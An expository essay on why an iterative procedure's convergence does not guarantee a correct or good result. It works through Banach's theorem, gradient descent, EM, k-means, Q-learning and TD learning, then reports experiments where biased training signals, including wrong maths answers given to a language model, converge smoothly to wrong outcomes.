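# Whether convergence of an iterative procedure guarantees a correct or good outcome

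## What does it mean for a procedure to converge, and what would make its result right?

An iterative procedure repeats a single step, each time starting from the previous result, and usually stops once the result barely changes. This is how engineers solve systems of equations with millions of unknowns, learning algorithms adjust their parameters, lenders refit credit models to their own borrowers' repayments, pricing software resets prices after each round of sales, and language models redraft their answers. In each case, someone has to decide how much to trust a result because it has stopped changing.

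Mathematicians say an iterative procedure converges when its results settle. Convergence guarantees a right answer for some procedures but not for others, depending on a property of the points where the procedure can settle. Convergence alone does not establish that property, so people can be mistaken when they infer, as they often do, that an answer must be right because the procedure had every opportunity to change it and didn't.

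### Fixed points and their basins

The state of a procedure is whatever it carries from one step to the next, such as a number, a list of parameters, or the draft of an essay. The update rule turns the current state into the next one. If f is the rule and x₀ is the starting state, then x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), and so on. The procedure converges if its states approach a single limit, meaning that for any tolerance, however small, every state from some step onward lies within that tolerance of the limit.

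A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. If the rule is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output, then any limit of the iteration is a fixed point. Hackbusch (2016) shows this in *Iterative Methods*, a textbook chapter on solving large linear systems, by taking the limit of both sides of xₘ₊₁ = f(xₘ). Without continuity, the limit may not be a fixed point. For example, if a rule halves every number except 0 and sends 0 to 1, the iteration converges to 0 from any positive start, even though 0 is not a fixed point.

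A procedure can have a fixed point without converging to it. The rule x → 2x leaves 0 unchanged but doubles every other number's distance from 0. The rule x → 1 − x leaves ½ unchanged, but from any other starting point it alternates between two values forever (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7). A fixed point is stable if the procedure returns to it after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl but not to the top of an upturned one.

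The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the procedure ends there. Basins can have very irregular shapes. Newton's method, the standard way to find where a curve crosses zero, follows the tangent line at the current guess to the axis and takes the crossing as the next guess. The curve x³ − 2x² − 11x + 12 crosses zero at −3, 1 and 4. The method ends at 4 when it starts from 2.35287527, at −3 from 2.35284172, and at 1 from 2.352836323. All three endpoints are stable and solve the equation, but whether someone who needs the largest root gets it can depend on the fifth decimal place of the starting guess.

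### Banach's theorem

The best-known guarantee of convergence comes from Stefan Banach's doctoral thesis of 1920, published in 1922. Suppose that the update rule shrinks all distances by a fixed factor: for some number c below 1, and for every pair of states x and x′,

distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ c · distance(x, x′).

Such a rule is a contraction. Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that the procedure converges to it from any start. (The space of states must also be complete, which means roughly that it has no gaps where a limit ought to be. The fractions alone have such a gap at √2.)

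Conrad's lecture notes, *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, give the full proof, outlined here. Applying the rule to two fixed points leaves the distance between them unchanged, but the rule must also shrink that distance by the factor c. The distance must therefore be zero, so there is at most one fixed point. The procedure also converges to a fixed point. If the first step has length s, the next has length at most cs, the one after that at most c²s, and all the steps after the nth add up to at most cⁿs/(1 − c), which goes to zero as n grows. The states therefore get arbitrarily close to one another, and because the space is complete, they have a limit. That limit is a fixed point because every contraction is continuous.

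The same argument gives a useful stopping rule. The distance from the current state to the fixed point is at most c/(1 − c) times the length of the last step. In Conrad's example, c = 2/3 and the last step is shorter than 10⁻¹⁰, so the current state is within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the fixed point. Where this bound holds, it supports the idea that a result that has nearly stopped changing is close to the fixed point.

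Even that guarantee needs the single factor c. The rule x → x + 1/x brings any two states from 1 upwards closer together, but no single factor below 1 covers every pair, and the rule has no fixed point because it always adds something. Starting from 1, the states run 1, 2, 2.5, 2.9, and the steps between them keep shrinking towards zero. After about half a million steps, the state is near 1,000 and moves by about 0.001 at a time. A programmer who stops the run when the change falls below 0.001 will report an answer of about 1,000, and one who waits for 0.0001 will report about 10,000, although no answer exists.

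Banach's theorem does not guarantee that the fixed point is the one anybody wanted. Its hypotheses concern the update rule and a way of measuring distance, and they don't mention a target. A target here is the result sought, defined without reference to the procedure that looks for it. For example, pressing the cosine key of a calculator repeatedly (in radians) produces a convergent sequence. On the interval from 0 to 1 the cosine is a contraction with c of about 0.84, and after 22 presses starting from 0, Conrad's bounds place the fixed point between 0.7381 and 0.7399. This fixed point is the right answer if the question was which x satisfies cos x = x, but it is of no use for most other questions.

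### A square root and a heating loop

A very old procedure for finding √2 replaces a guess x with (x + 2/x)/2, the average of x and 2/x. If x is too small, 2/x is too large, and their average is closer to √2. Starting from 1, the procedure gives 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216 and 1.41421356. Starting from 10, a much worse guess, it gives 5.1, 2.746, 1.737, 1.444, 1.4145 and 1.414214.

This result is trustworthy for two reasons. First, a fixed point has to satisfy x = (x + 2/x)/2, which rearranges to x = 2/x and then to x² = 2, the equation we set out to solve, so the only positive fixed point is √2. Second, the procedure converges to √2 from any positive guess. Conrad works through the case of √3, and the same algebra for 2 shows that any positive guess lands at or above √2 after one step, and that the rule at least halves the distance between any two values in that range. Banach's theorem then guarantees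 convergence.

Negative starting guesses converge to −√2. This is a correct result if the task was to find a number whose square is 2, but not if it was to find the length of a unit square's diagonal, even though the rule, the fixed point and its stability are the same in both cases.

Suppose a heating loop has a set point of 20 degrees and a sensor that reads 2 degrees high. At each step, the controller changes the room's temperature by half of the apparent error, which is the set point minus the sensor's reading. When the room is at 10 degrees, the sensor reads 12, the apparent error is 8, and the room warms by 4 degrees to 14. The next temperatures are 16, 17, 17.5 and 17.75, and the room settles at 18, where the sensor reads 20 and the apparent error is zero.

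The heating loop follows the rule x → x/2 + 9. Conrad shows that any rule x → mx + b is a contraction when m lies strictly between −1 and 1, and that its fixed point is b/(1 − m), which here is 9/(1/2) = 18. The loop meets every condition of Banach's theorem, so it has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting temperature. If somebody with a good thermometer sets the room by hand to exactly 20, the right temperature, the loop moves it to 19, then 18.5, then 18.25, approaching 18.

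The stopping rule also works. With c = ½, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most the length of the last step, so at 17.75, after a step of 0.25, the room is within 0.25 degrees of 18. But it is also 2.25 degrees from the target, and no calculation from the step lengths can reveal that. A more aggressive controller doesn't help, because one that corrects the whole apparent error at once still goes from 10 to 18.

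With an accurate sensor, the rule would be x → x/2 + 10 and the room would settle at 20. The sensor's error changes only the added constant, so it shifts the temperature at which the room settles but doesn't affect whether or how fast the loop converges, which depends on the factor ½.

The same separation holds in large linear systems. Write the rule as x → Mx + Nb, where x is a list of unknowns, b is the right-hand side of the equations, and M and N are tables of coefficients. Whether the procedure converges from every start depends only on M. Hackbusch proves that it does so exactly when M's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The limit also depends on N and b. Meister's university lecture slides, *Iterative Solvers for Large Linear Systems*, use the example 0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂ = 0.3 and −0.2x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 0.3, whose solution is (1, 1). When the procedure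 starts from (21, −19), the error soon shrinks to about 0.7 of its previous size at each step, and it is below 0.0002 after thirty steps. If a coding mistake doubled the right-hand side, M would not change, so the procedure would converge just as reliably, but to (2, 2) instead of (1, 1).

### Stable, correct, optimal, good

People who praise a procedure's result may mean any of four things, and they often confuse them. A result is stable if the procedure returns to it after a small disturbance. It is correct if it matches the target. It is optimal if it is the best available by a stated objective, such as lowest cost. It is good if it is acceptable given the interests of those it affects.

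At 18 degrees the heating loop is stable but incorrect. If the landlord's stated objective is to spend as little on fuel as possible without letting the pipes freeze, the optimal setting is not far above freezing, well below both 18 and 20. If the tenant is ill and needs 22, replacing the sensor would make the loop correct, at 20, but the outcome would still not be good. The update rule is enough to tell whether the loop is stable, but correctness also depends on what temperature was wanted, optimality on what the landlord is trying to minimise and what the alternatives are, and goodness on who lives in the flat.

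A correct answer can also lack stability. The rule x → 2/x has √2 as its only positive fixed point, just as the averaging rule does, but starting from 1, it alternates between 1 and 2 forever. A procedure can be useful without converging. Hackbusch describes defect correction, which combines two approximations of the same differential equation, one easy to solve and one accurate. A few steps give the desired accuracy, and the user can stop there, even when the accurate approximation is singular (its equations do not determine a single solution) and the iteration has no unique limit.

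In some problems, the target is by definition the point that minimizes the objective function. Correct and optimal then mean the same thing, and using one word for both does no harm. The habit causes confusion when people carry it over to problems where the two differ.

### The premise that links convergence to correctness

The argument from convergence to correctness is as follows. The procedure has converged to a state x\*. Because its update rule is continuous, x\* is a fixed point. Every fixed point that the procedure can reach is a solution, so x\* is a solution.

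We can use mathematical analysis to show that the limit of a procedure is a fixed point. To conclude that the limit is also correct, we need the premise that every reachable fixed point is a solution, and we have to establish that separately for each procedure.

Numerical analysts call an iterative method consistent if every solution is a fixed point. Hackbusch distinguishes this from the reverse condition, that every fixed point is a solution. Consistency alone does not ensure that a convergent method reaches a solution. For example, the rule x → x is consistent with every system of equations and converges immediately from any start, but it returns the initial guess, whether or not that guess is a solution.

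Hackbusch excludes such cases with a stricter definition of "convergent", which requires that the limit exist and be the same from every starting point. Meister describes this as the method having "a unique destination". Under this definition, a consistent method must converge to the solution, because the solution is a fixed point and the method has only one.

There are two common ways to establish the premise. One is to show that f(x) = x is the target equation rearranged, as with the averaging rule for √2. The other is to show that the target is the only fixed point, which Banach's theorem can help with. The heating loop's target is not a fixed point at all, since the rule returns 19 when given 20. But this check requires knowing the target, and people mostly run iterative procedures because they don't know it. A solution to an equation can be checked by substitution, since anyone can square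 1.41421356 and see that the result is very nearly 2 without knowing √2 beforehand, but a credit model or a price can't be checked this way.

A solution also has to solve the problem that somebody cares about. Hackbusch remarks that inconsistent iterations usually result from a programming bug, but he includes a deliberate one. It mixes two approximations of a differential equation and converges to a limit that solves neither approximate system. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the aim was to solve the differential equation.

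The premise can fail in several ways, and in the last case below it can hold for the problem as stated while the outcome is still bad:

- The rule may have several fixed points, only some of them solutions, so that the start decides the result, as when a search halts at a local optimum that beats its neighbours and nothing further away.
- The guiding signal, meaning the measurement, label, reward or score that the loop uses to update itself, may be wrong, and the loop then settles where the signal looks right.
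- Data may be missing, because the procedure's own choices have stopped producing the observations that would expose its error.
- The world may react to the result, so that even where retraining a model on data it has influenced is a contraction, the model it settles on need not be the best one to deploy.
- The fixed point may suit everyone whose interests the procedure takes into account while harming third parties whose interests it leaves out.

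## What do convergence theorems prove about the point that is reached?

Some standard convergence theorems for learning algorithms prove only that another small step from the limit would not improve the result. Others prove that the result is the best possible, but they need a further assumption about the problem, the model or the data.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly moving downhill. If f is the function and ∇f(x) is its slope at x, the update rule is x → x − η∇f(x), where the step size η is a small positive number. A state is a fixed point exactly when the slope there is zero.

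The usual theorem assumes that f has a lower bound and that its slope changes no faster than some rate L. If η is at most 1/L, each step lowers f by at least (η/2)·|∇f(x)|². Since f can't fall below its bound, the slopes along the path must tend to zero. The states themselves may not converge. On f(x) = e^(−x), for example, they go to infinity as the slope tends to zero. If the states do converge, the limit may not be a minimum, because the slope is also zero at a maximum and at a saddle point, which is lowest in some directions and highest in others, like a mountain pass.

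If a smooth function is convex, any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum. Convex means that the function's graph never falls below any of its tangents, so f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for every x and y. When the slope at x is zero, the last term is zero, which leaves f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y. Fitting a straight line by least squares is a convex problem, so when gradient descent converges there, it converges to the best-fitting line.

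The function f(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² is not convex, and its slope is zero at −1, 0 and 2. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent from 0.1 ends at 2, the global minimum, where f is −32. From −0.1 it ends at −1, a local minimum, where f is −5, which is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. From exactly 0, a local maximum, it never moves.

Getting stuck at a point like 0 is unlikely in practice. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves this for functions with the "strict saddle" property, meaning that every point of zero slope is either a local minimum or a point where the function curves downwards in at least one direction. From a random start and with a small enough constant step, gradient descent on such a function reaches a local minimum or goes towards minus infinity, with probability 1. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends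 the result to functions whose points of zero slope form continuous lines or surfaces, provided that the iteration has a limit. Some assumption about the function is necessary, because finding even a local minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows a method that does it efficiently for every function. The theorem doesn't show whether gradient descent will reach −1 or 2, since both are local minima.

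### The EM algorithm

Statisticians often have data that mix several groups without labels, such as a list of heights that doesn't record who is an adult and who is a child. A Gaussian mixture model treats each group as a bell curve with an unknown centre. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the centres by alternating two steps. It first uses the current centres to compute the probability that each group produced each data point. It then moves each centre to the average of the data, weighted by the probabilities for its group.

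An EM step never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model gives to the observed data and the usual measure of fit. Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, proved that, under conditions that many practical models meet, every limit point of EM is a stationary point of the likelihood, where its slope is zero. If the likelihood has a single peak and satisfies a differentiability condition, EM converges to that peak. Wu treated the convergence of the estimates as a separate question, because the likelihood can level off while the estimates keep moving.

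Even with unlimited data, a procedure whose score never falls may not reach the highest score, because it can stop at a local maximum that is not global. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows that the likelihood can have such maxima with unlimited data from equally weighted, round groups, for any number of groups from three upwards, even when the groups are far apart. This disproves Nathan Srebro's conjecture that every local maximum in this setting is a global one.

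To illustrate their counterexample, suppose the true centres are at −10, 10 and 1,000, each with a spread of 1. The likelihood has a local maximum near (0, 1,000, 1,000), where one centre covers the two left-hand groups and two centres share the right-hand one. Moving one of those two centres to the left-hand groups would improve the fit, but the points there are assigned almost entirely to the much closer centre at 0, so they have almost no influence on the other two. Small moves only worsen the fit on the right. Jin and colleagues proved that the likelihood at such a maximum can be worse than the best by any amount, if the groups are far enough apart. Their proof uses the infinite-sample likelihood, so collecting more data cannot help.

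EM is commonly started from centres drawn at random from the data, and this can make it very likely to reach a bad local maximum. Jin and colleagues constructed mixtures of M groups for which such a start fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a positive constant. The groups lie in two distant halves, each half splits into two distant quarters, and so on. If each half receives at least one starting centre, no centre ever crosses to the other half. EM can therefore succeed only if the right number of centres start in each half, each quarter and each smaller division. (A start with every centre in one half could also succeed, but this is very improbable.) By their recursion, the chance of a start that could succeed is at most about 20% with 8 groups, 2% with 16 and 0.02% with 32.

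They also proved that a variant of EM that takes small gradient steps has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle point. The results on escaping saddles therefore apply here, but the procedure still fails because it ends at local maxima.

This is a worst case, and real data may not have such a nested structure. But the theorem shows there is no general guarantee that EM finds the best fit from a random start.

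### K-means

K-means divides data points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until no point changes cluster. Neither step can increase the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centres, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so with a fixed rule for ties, the procedure always stops.

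In one example, k-means starts with centres at (5,0) and (5,1) and four points at the corners of a long rectangle, (0,0), (0,1), (10,0) and (10,1). The squared distance from (0,0) is 25 to the first centre and 26 to the second, so k-means assigns it to the first. By symmetry, it assigns (10,0) to the first centre too, and the two upper points to the second. The means of these pairs are (5,0) and (5,1), so the centres don't move and k-means stops. The sum of squared distances is 4 × 25 = 100.

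The best clustering puts the two left-hand points in one cluster and the two right-hand points in the other, with centres at (0,½) and (10,½). Each point is then ½ from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × ¼ = 1.

The bad clustering is also a stable fixed point. If we move one of the centres sideways by 0.09, every point keeps its cluster and the next step puts the centre back. Widening the rectangle makes this clustering arbitrarily worse than the best one. For a rectangle of height 1 and width w ≥ 1, its sum of squared distances is 4 × (w/2)² = w², while the minimum is still 1. At a width of 1,000, k-means can stop at a sum a million times the minimum. Therefore, no theorem can guarantee that k-means ends within a fixed multiple of the minimum without further assumptions about the data or the starting centres.

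K-means doesn't always converge to a local minimum either, although people usually say it does. Li, Metel and Takeda (2025), in *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees*, trace this belief to a 1984 proof that contains an error, and they give a counterexample with five points on a line, at −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. Starting with centres at 0 and 2.5, k-means ends with centres at −2 and 2 and a sum of squared distances of 8.5. The point at 0 is equally far from both centres and stays in the left cluster only because of the tie-breaking rule. Moving it to the right cluster lowers the sum to about 5.17, and even shifting a small fraction of its weight would lower it.

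Li and colleagues propose a fix for this. When ordinary k-means stops, their algorithm checks whether moving any single point to another cluster would lower the cost. If so, it makes the move and resumes. On the rectangle, moving (0,0) to the upper cluster lowers the cost from 100 to about 67.3. The next assignment step puts (10,1) with (10,0), and the cost falls to 1. In experiments on synthetic and real data, they confirmed that ordinary k-means sometimes stops short of a local optimum and that their versions reach lower costs.

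The repaired algorithm guarantees only that reassigning any single point would not improve the result. If there were many points around each of −10, 10 and 1,000, and two of the three centres had settled in the group around 1,000, reassigning one point at a time would not move either centre to another group.

### Q-learning with a table

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It tries to maximize its total reward, with a reward s steps away multiplied by γˢ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. The estimate stands for the total discounted reward from taking a in x and acting optimally afterwards. After taking action a in state x, receiving reward r and arriving in state y, the agent updates one entry:

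Q(x, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(x, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(y, b)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in y, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are bounded, and that the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Every action must occur infinitely often in every state. For each table entry, the learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

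Without the condition on the sum of the learning rates, a procedure could converge to a wrong value merely because its steps shrink. Suppose that one entry starts at 0, the reward is always 10 and nothing follows it, so the right value is 10. With learning rates of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to only 1, the estimate goes to 5, 6.25 and 6.72, and converges to about 7.11. The rates shrink too fast for the estimate to get from its starting value to 10. The condition on the squares of the rates prevents the opposite problem, in which the rates stay too large and random variation in the rewards keeps moving the estimate.

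Watkins and Dayan's proof shows why Q-learning converges to the optimal values. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order. A player who wants to take action a in state x searches down from the top of the deck for a card with that state and action. The player then either replays what the card records or, with a probability set by the learning rate, discards it and looks further down. The values in the Q-learning table are exactly the optimal values for this card game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real world, so its optimal values do too. For this to happen, the deck must keep gaining cards for every state and action. An action that the agent never tries keeps its initial value, even if that value is wrong.

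The theorem is about as strong as a convergence result can be, since the limit is optimal whatever the starting table. But it gives no guarantee of how good the table is after any finite number of steps, and it applies only to tables. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### Temporal-difference learning with features

A table is impractical when there are more states than a computer can store. The usual alternative is to describe each state by a few numerical features and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts the weights to predict the rewards under a fixed policy (a fixed way of choosing actions). After moving from state s to state s′ with reward r, it changes the weights in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s), the difference between a new estimate that uses the reward just received and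 the old estimate V(s). A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each correction also applies to states visited earlier.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that this procedure converges with probability 1 if it learns from states in the order and at the frequencies in which the policy visits them, the features are not redundant, and the step sizes satisfy conditions like those for Q-learning. The limit is the only fixed point of a two-part operation, which first improves the current estimate by looking ahead at the rewards and then replaces the result with the closest function that the features can express. The fixed point is unique because the operation is a contraction.

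That fixed point need not be the best estimate that the features allow. In a shorter conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state the bound:

error at the limit ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error that the features allow.

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 1 for λ = 1, about 11 for λ = 0.9, and 100 for λ = 0. These are upper bounds, so the actual error may be smaller. In some settings, a sharper analysis lowers the bound for λ = 0 to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the smallest possible error is zero, so the procedure converges to the true values.

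Both errors are averages weighted by how often the policy visits each state. An error of 10 in a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps counts as much as an error of 0.1 everywhere. So even when the bound is small, the estimate can be very bad in a rare state, which could be the state that matters most.

### Data from another policy

The data often come from a policy other than the one under study, as when a hospital evaluates a new treatment rule using records made under the old one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that TD learning can diverge on such data. In response, other researchers designed variants that converge, but Kolter (2011) showed in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* that the point they converge to can be arbitrarily poor.

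His example has two states, with true values of 1 and 1.05. From either state the process moves to each with probability ½, and the discount factor is 0.99. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so a weight of 1 gives an estimate that is wrong by only 0.001, in the second state. The policy under study visits the two states equally often. If the data do too, TD learning gives values of about 0.998 and 1.049, very close to the true values.

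If the first state's share of the data rises to 71%, Kolter's formula gives values of 3.68 and 3.86. At 71.1% it gives 10.5 and 11.0, and the error grows without limit as the share approaches 71.14%. Below that share, even the ordinary TD update still converges if it is averaged over the data and takes small enough steps. An engineer would notice if the weight diverged, but at 71.1% it converges to a value ten times too large. Kolter concludes that convergence is "not a sufficient criterion for a good learning system".

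### What turns convergence into correctness

Convexity makes the limit of gradient descent correct because it rules out fixed points that aren't solutions, and weaker properties can sometimes do the same. One example is low-rank matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two much thinner ones. The problem isn't convex, but *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) describes many versions in which every local minimum is global. The only other points where gradient descent could get stuck are then saddle points, and from a random start it almost surely escapes them, though this can be slow. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) proves a similar result for neural networks without the non-linear steps that practical networks use. With two layers, almost every start leads to a global minimum.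 With three or more, the theorem guarantees only the best solution among matrices of some fixed rank (the number of independent rows), which may not be the best overall.

Changing the model can also remove the traps. In *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (2025, revised August 2026), Zhou, Xu and colleagues study the mixtures on which EM fails, but give the model more components than the data have groups, on the order of m log m for m groups. With high probability, a gradient version of EM then converges from a random start to the true distribution. The surplus components either duplicate true ones or end up with no weight. This is the first such guarantee for more than two groups, and it doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, whose result is for models with exactly as many components as groups. The guarantee requires widely separated groups, with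 a gap that grows with the number of dimensions and components, and data that come from a mixture of round bell curves. Real data never follow such a model exactly, and convergence under a misspecified model has its own problems.

TD learning is exact when the features can represent the true values exactly, but a theorem that relies on this condition can be fragile. If the feature in Kolter's second state were exactly 1.05, the fixed point would be exactly right for every mix of data except one, where the equations have no unique solution. Changing the feature by 0.001 makes the error unbounded. When the data come from the policy under study, the same change does almost no harm, because the bound limits the error to a multiple of the smallest achievable error. Nearly everyone in practice uses an approximate model, and for them a bound of this kind is more useful than a guarantee that holds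 only for perfect features.

The remaining condition concerns the data. Q-learning with a table requires every action to keep occurring in every state, but the proportions don't matter. TD learning with features also requires the proportions to match, at least approximately, those the policy itself produces. Kolter identifies a set of data distributions for which the error at the fixed point is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable error, where κ is 1 for an exact match and grows as the proportions move away from the policy's own. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 199 even for an exact match.

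## What happens when the signal that guides the loop is wrong?

The guarantees for gradient descent, EM and Q-learning all assume that the procedure uses the correct slope, likelihood or reward for its updates. If the signal contains a persistent error, the procedure may converge just as reliably to a different point. The distance between that point and the target depends mostly on whether the error shrinks as the procedure approaches the target.

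### A constant error in the gradient

Suppose that gradient descent is minimizing a loss f(x), but every slope it receives is off by the same amount b. The update rule becomes

x → x − η(∇f(x) + b).

This is ordinary gradient descent on a different function, f(x) + b·x, which is the original loss with a tilt added. Assume that f is γ-strongly convex, meaning roughly that its upward curvature is at least γ everywhere (γ is not a discount factor here), and that its slope doesn't change too fast. The tilt doesn't affect the curvature, so for a small enough step size the rule is still a contraction with exactly one fixed point. At that point the procedure receives a slope of zero, but the true slope is −b, so the point is not the minimum of f.

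Strong convexity also limits how far the fixed point can be from the minimum. The slope of f changes by at least γ per unit of distance and differs by |b| between the two points, so they are at most |b|/γ apart. The parabola f(x) = (γ/2)(x − 3)² reaches this limit, since its minimum is at 3 and the procedure settles at 3 − b/γ. With b = 0.2, it settles at 2.8 if γ = 1, but at −17 if γ = 0.01. A small error moves the fixed point furthest when the loss is flat, because the procedure has to travel a long way before the true slope is steep enough to cancel the error.

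Every internal measure looks normal. The steps shrink, the slope that the procedure receives goes to zero, and the tilted loss falls to its minimum. A smaller step size η doesn't help, because it doesn't move the fixed point. The heating loop that settled at 18 degrees is an example, with b = 2 and γ = 1.

Random errors that average to zero are less of a problem than bias, because smaller steps reduce their effect. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) analyses gradient descent with noisy slopes. It finds that the step size controls the error from noise, but that bias can add further error that the step size doesn't control.

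Some biases are harmless. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) shows that the procedure can be as accurate as without bias if the bias is always smaller than the true slope. For example, an instrument that reports every slope 30% too low still reports zero where the true slope is zero, so it slows the procedure without moving the fixed point. A bias that fades over time can also be harmless. In a ten-dimensional least-squares test in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024), the effect of a constant bias never went away, but a bias that shrank as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of steps, left the rate of convergence unchanged.

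### Training on data with a known error

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable but Wrong* that gradient descent with a persistent bias converges to a single point that isn't the target. They then look for the same pattern in neural networks, whose losses are not convex, by adding a known error to the training signal and measuring the result against correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues' introductory example uses 433 chest X-rays from a public collection to train and test a standard image-recognition network to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. The beam in a chest X-ray can pass from front to back or from back to front. They chose the training images so that every enlarged heart came from a front-to-back view and every normal heart from a back-to-front view. The network scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern, but 39.6% on 53 test images that broke it, which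 is worse than guessing. It can't have relied on the view alone, or it would have got nearly all of the test images wrong, but it clearly relied on it heavily. The validation data didn't provide the independent check people often expect from it, because the same selection had shaped the training data.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on correct solutions. They then multiplied the final answer by 1.25 in every problem that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions, and added a line of working to match. These problems made up 40% of the training data, and the rest stayed correct. Over 8,000 steps, the training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy on 207 test questions of the affected kind fell from 67% to 11% after 1,000 steps and to about 6% after 3,000. On the other test questions,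 it fell only from 77% to about 70%.

Unsurprisingly, a model trained on wrong answers gives wrong answers, but the loss curve shows no sign of the problem. An engineer who watched only the loss would think the training had gone very well.

Zhang and colleagues found that random errors in the training data did much less damage than systematic ones. When they randomly changed the labels of about half the training images of cars in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network still recognized 92–94% of cars in the test set. When they instead chose wrong labels that reinforced the network's own most likely mistakes, final accuracy on cars averaged between 23% and 50%, with large differences between runs. Adding a faint mark to the corner of every training image of a car, with all the labels correct, eventually lowered accuracy on unmarked cars to about 60%.

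### The reinforcement-learning runs

The reinforcement-learning results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, for a million steps on the correct reward, then for up to a million more on a corrupted signal. With probability p, one kind of corruption flipped the sign of the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. At p = 0.3 there was no clear pattern, as returns after a million steps were 21% lower for Hopper but 15% higher for Walker. At p = 0.7, returns fell by 98% for both.

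The theory of biased gradients predicts roughly this. Flipping a number's sign with probability p multiplies its average by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3, the signal still points the right way on average, at 40% of its strength, so the bias is the harmless kind. At 0.5 the signal averages to zero and the robot gets only noise, and at 0.7 it points the wrong way on average. This calculation is approximate because the training algorithm also limits the size of each update. Zhang and colleagues checked only that the updates continued without numerical breakdown, and say these runs do not establish strict convergence. The results therefore show that a bad signal ruins performance without crashing the training, but they don't show that the robots settled on a wrong policy.

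The other corruption subtracted 1 from every reward, and Hopper's true return fell from about 3,190 to between 1,860 and 2,250. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a fixed shift that doesn't depend on the policy, but policies that keep the robot upright for longer lose more in total. According to the simulator's documentation, Gymnasium's *Hopper*, an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and by default the robot earns exactly 1 for each step that it stays upright, which the penalty cancels. If all episodes had the same length, every policy would lose the same total and the best policy would stay the best.

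For example, suppose a careful policy earns 2 per step for moving forward and lasts all 1,000 steps, while a reckless one earns 3.5 per step and falls after 600. Ignoring discounting, the true returns are 3,000 and 2,700. After the penalty they are 2,000 and 2,100, so the reckless policy now has the higher return. This could explain at least part of the fall in Hopper's returns. The signal would still be wrong, but the problem would be that it rewards a different behaviour, not that a constant offset disrupts learning. Repeating the test with fixed-length episodes, which the simulator allows, would help separate the two explanations.

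Other experiments suggest that small rewards and penalties at each step matter a great deal. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a walking robot with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and found that a bonus of 1 worked best even when they tested the robot without it. A penalty can do harm even if it leaves the best policy unchanged. In a path-finding task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small penalty for each step off the path left every type of network with a success rate of zero. The agents stayed on squares they knew were safe until time ran out. Meanwhile, the prediction error of the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future rewards, was close to zero.

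### Correcting an error after the loop has settled

Once a loop has settled on a wrong answer, extra data help only if they bear on the mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated search for the best candidate in a five-dimensional space. Region A was broad and easy to find, while region B was better on average (0.73 against 0.67) but narrow and remote. Each run collected 332 observations, 300 of them at points the search had chosen. In 19 of the 20 runs, the final model ranked A above B and the search had found nothing better than A. Zhang and colleagues kept those 19 runs for the correction test.

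Ten extra observations at random points corrected the ranking in none of the 19 runs. A single observation near B corrected it in 13, and five near B corrected it in all 19. A control used the same past data but a different underlying truth, in which A really was better. None of the additions overturned the correct ranking in the control.

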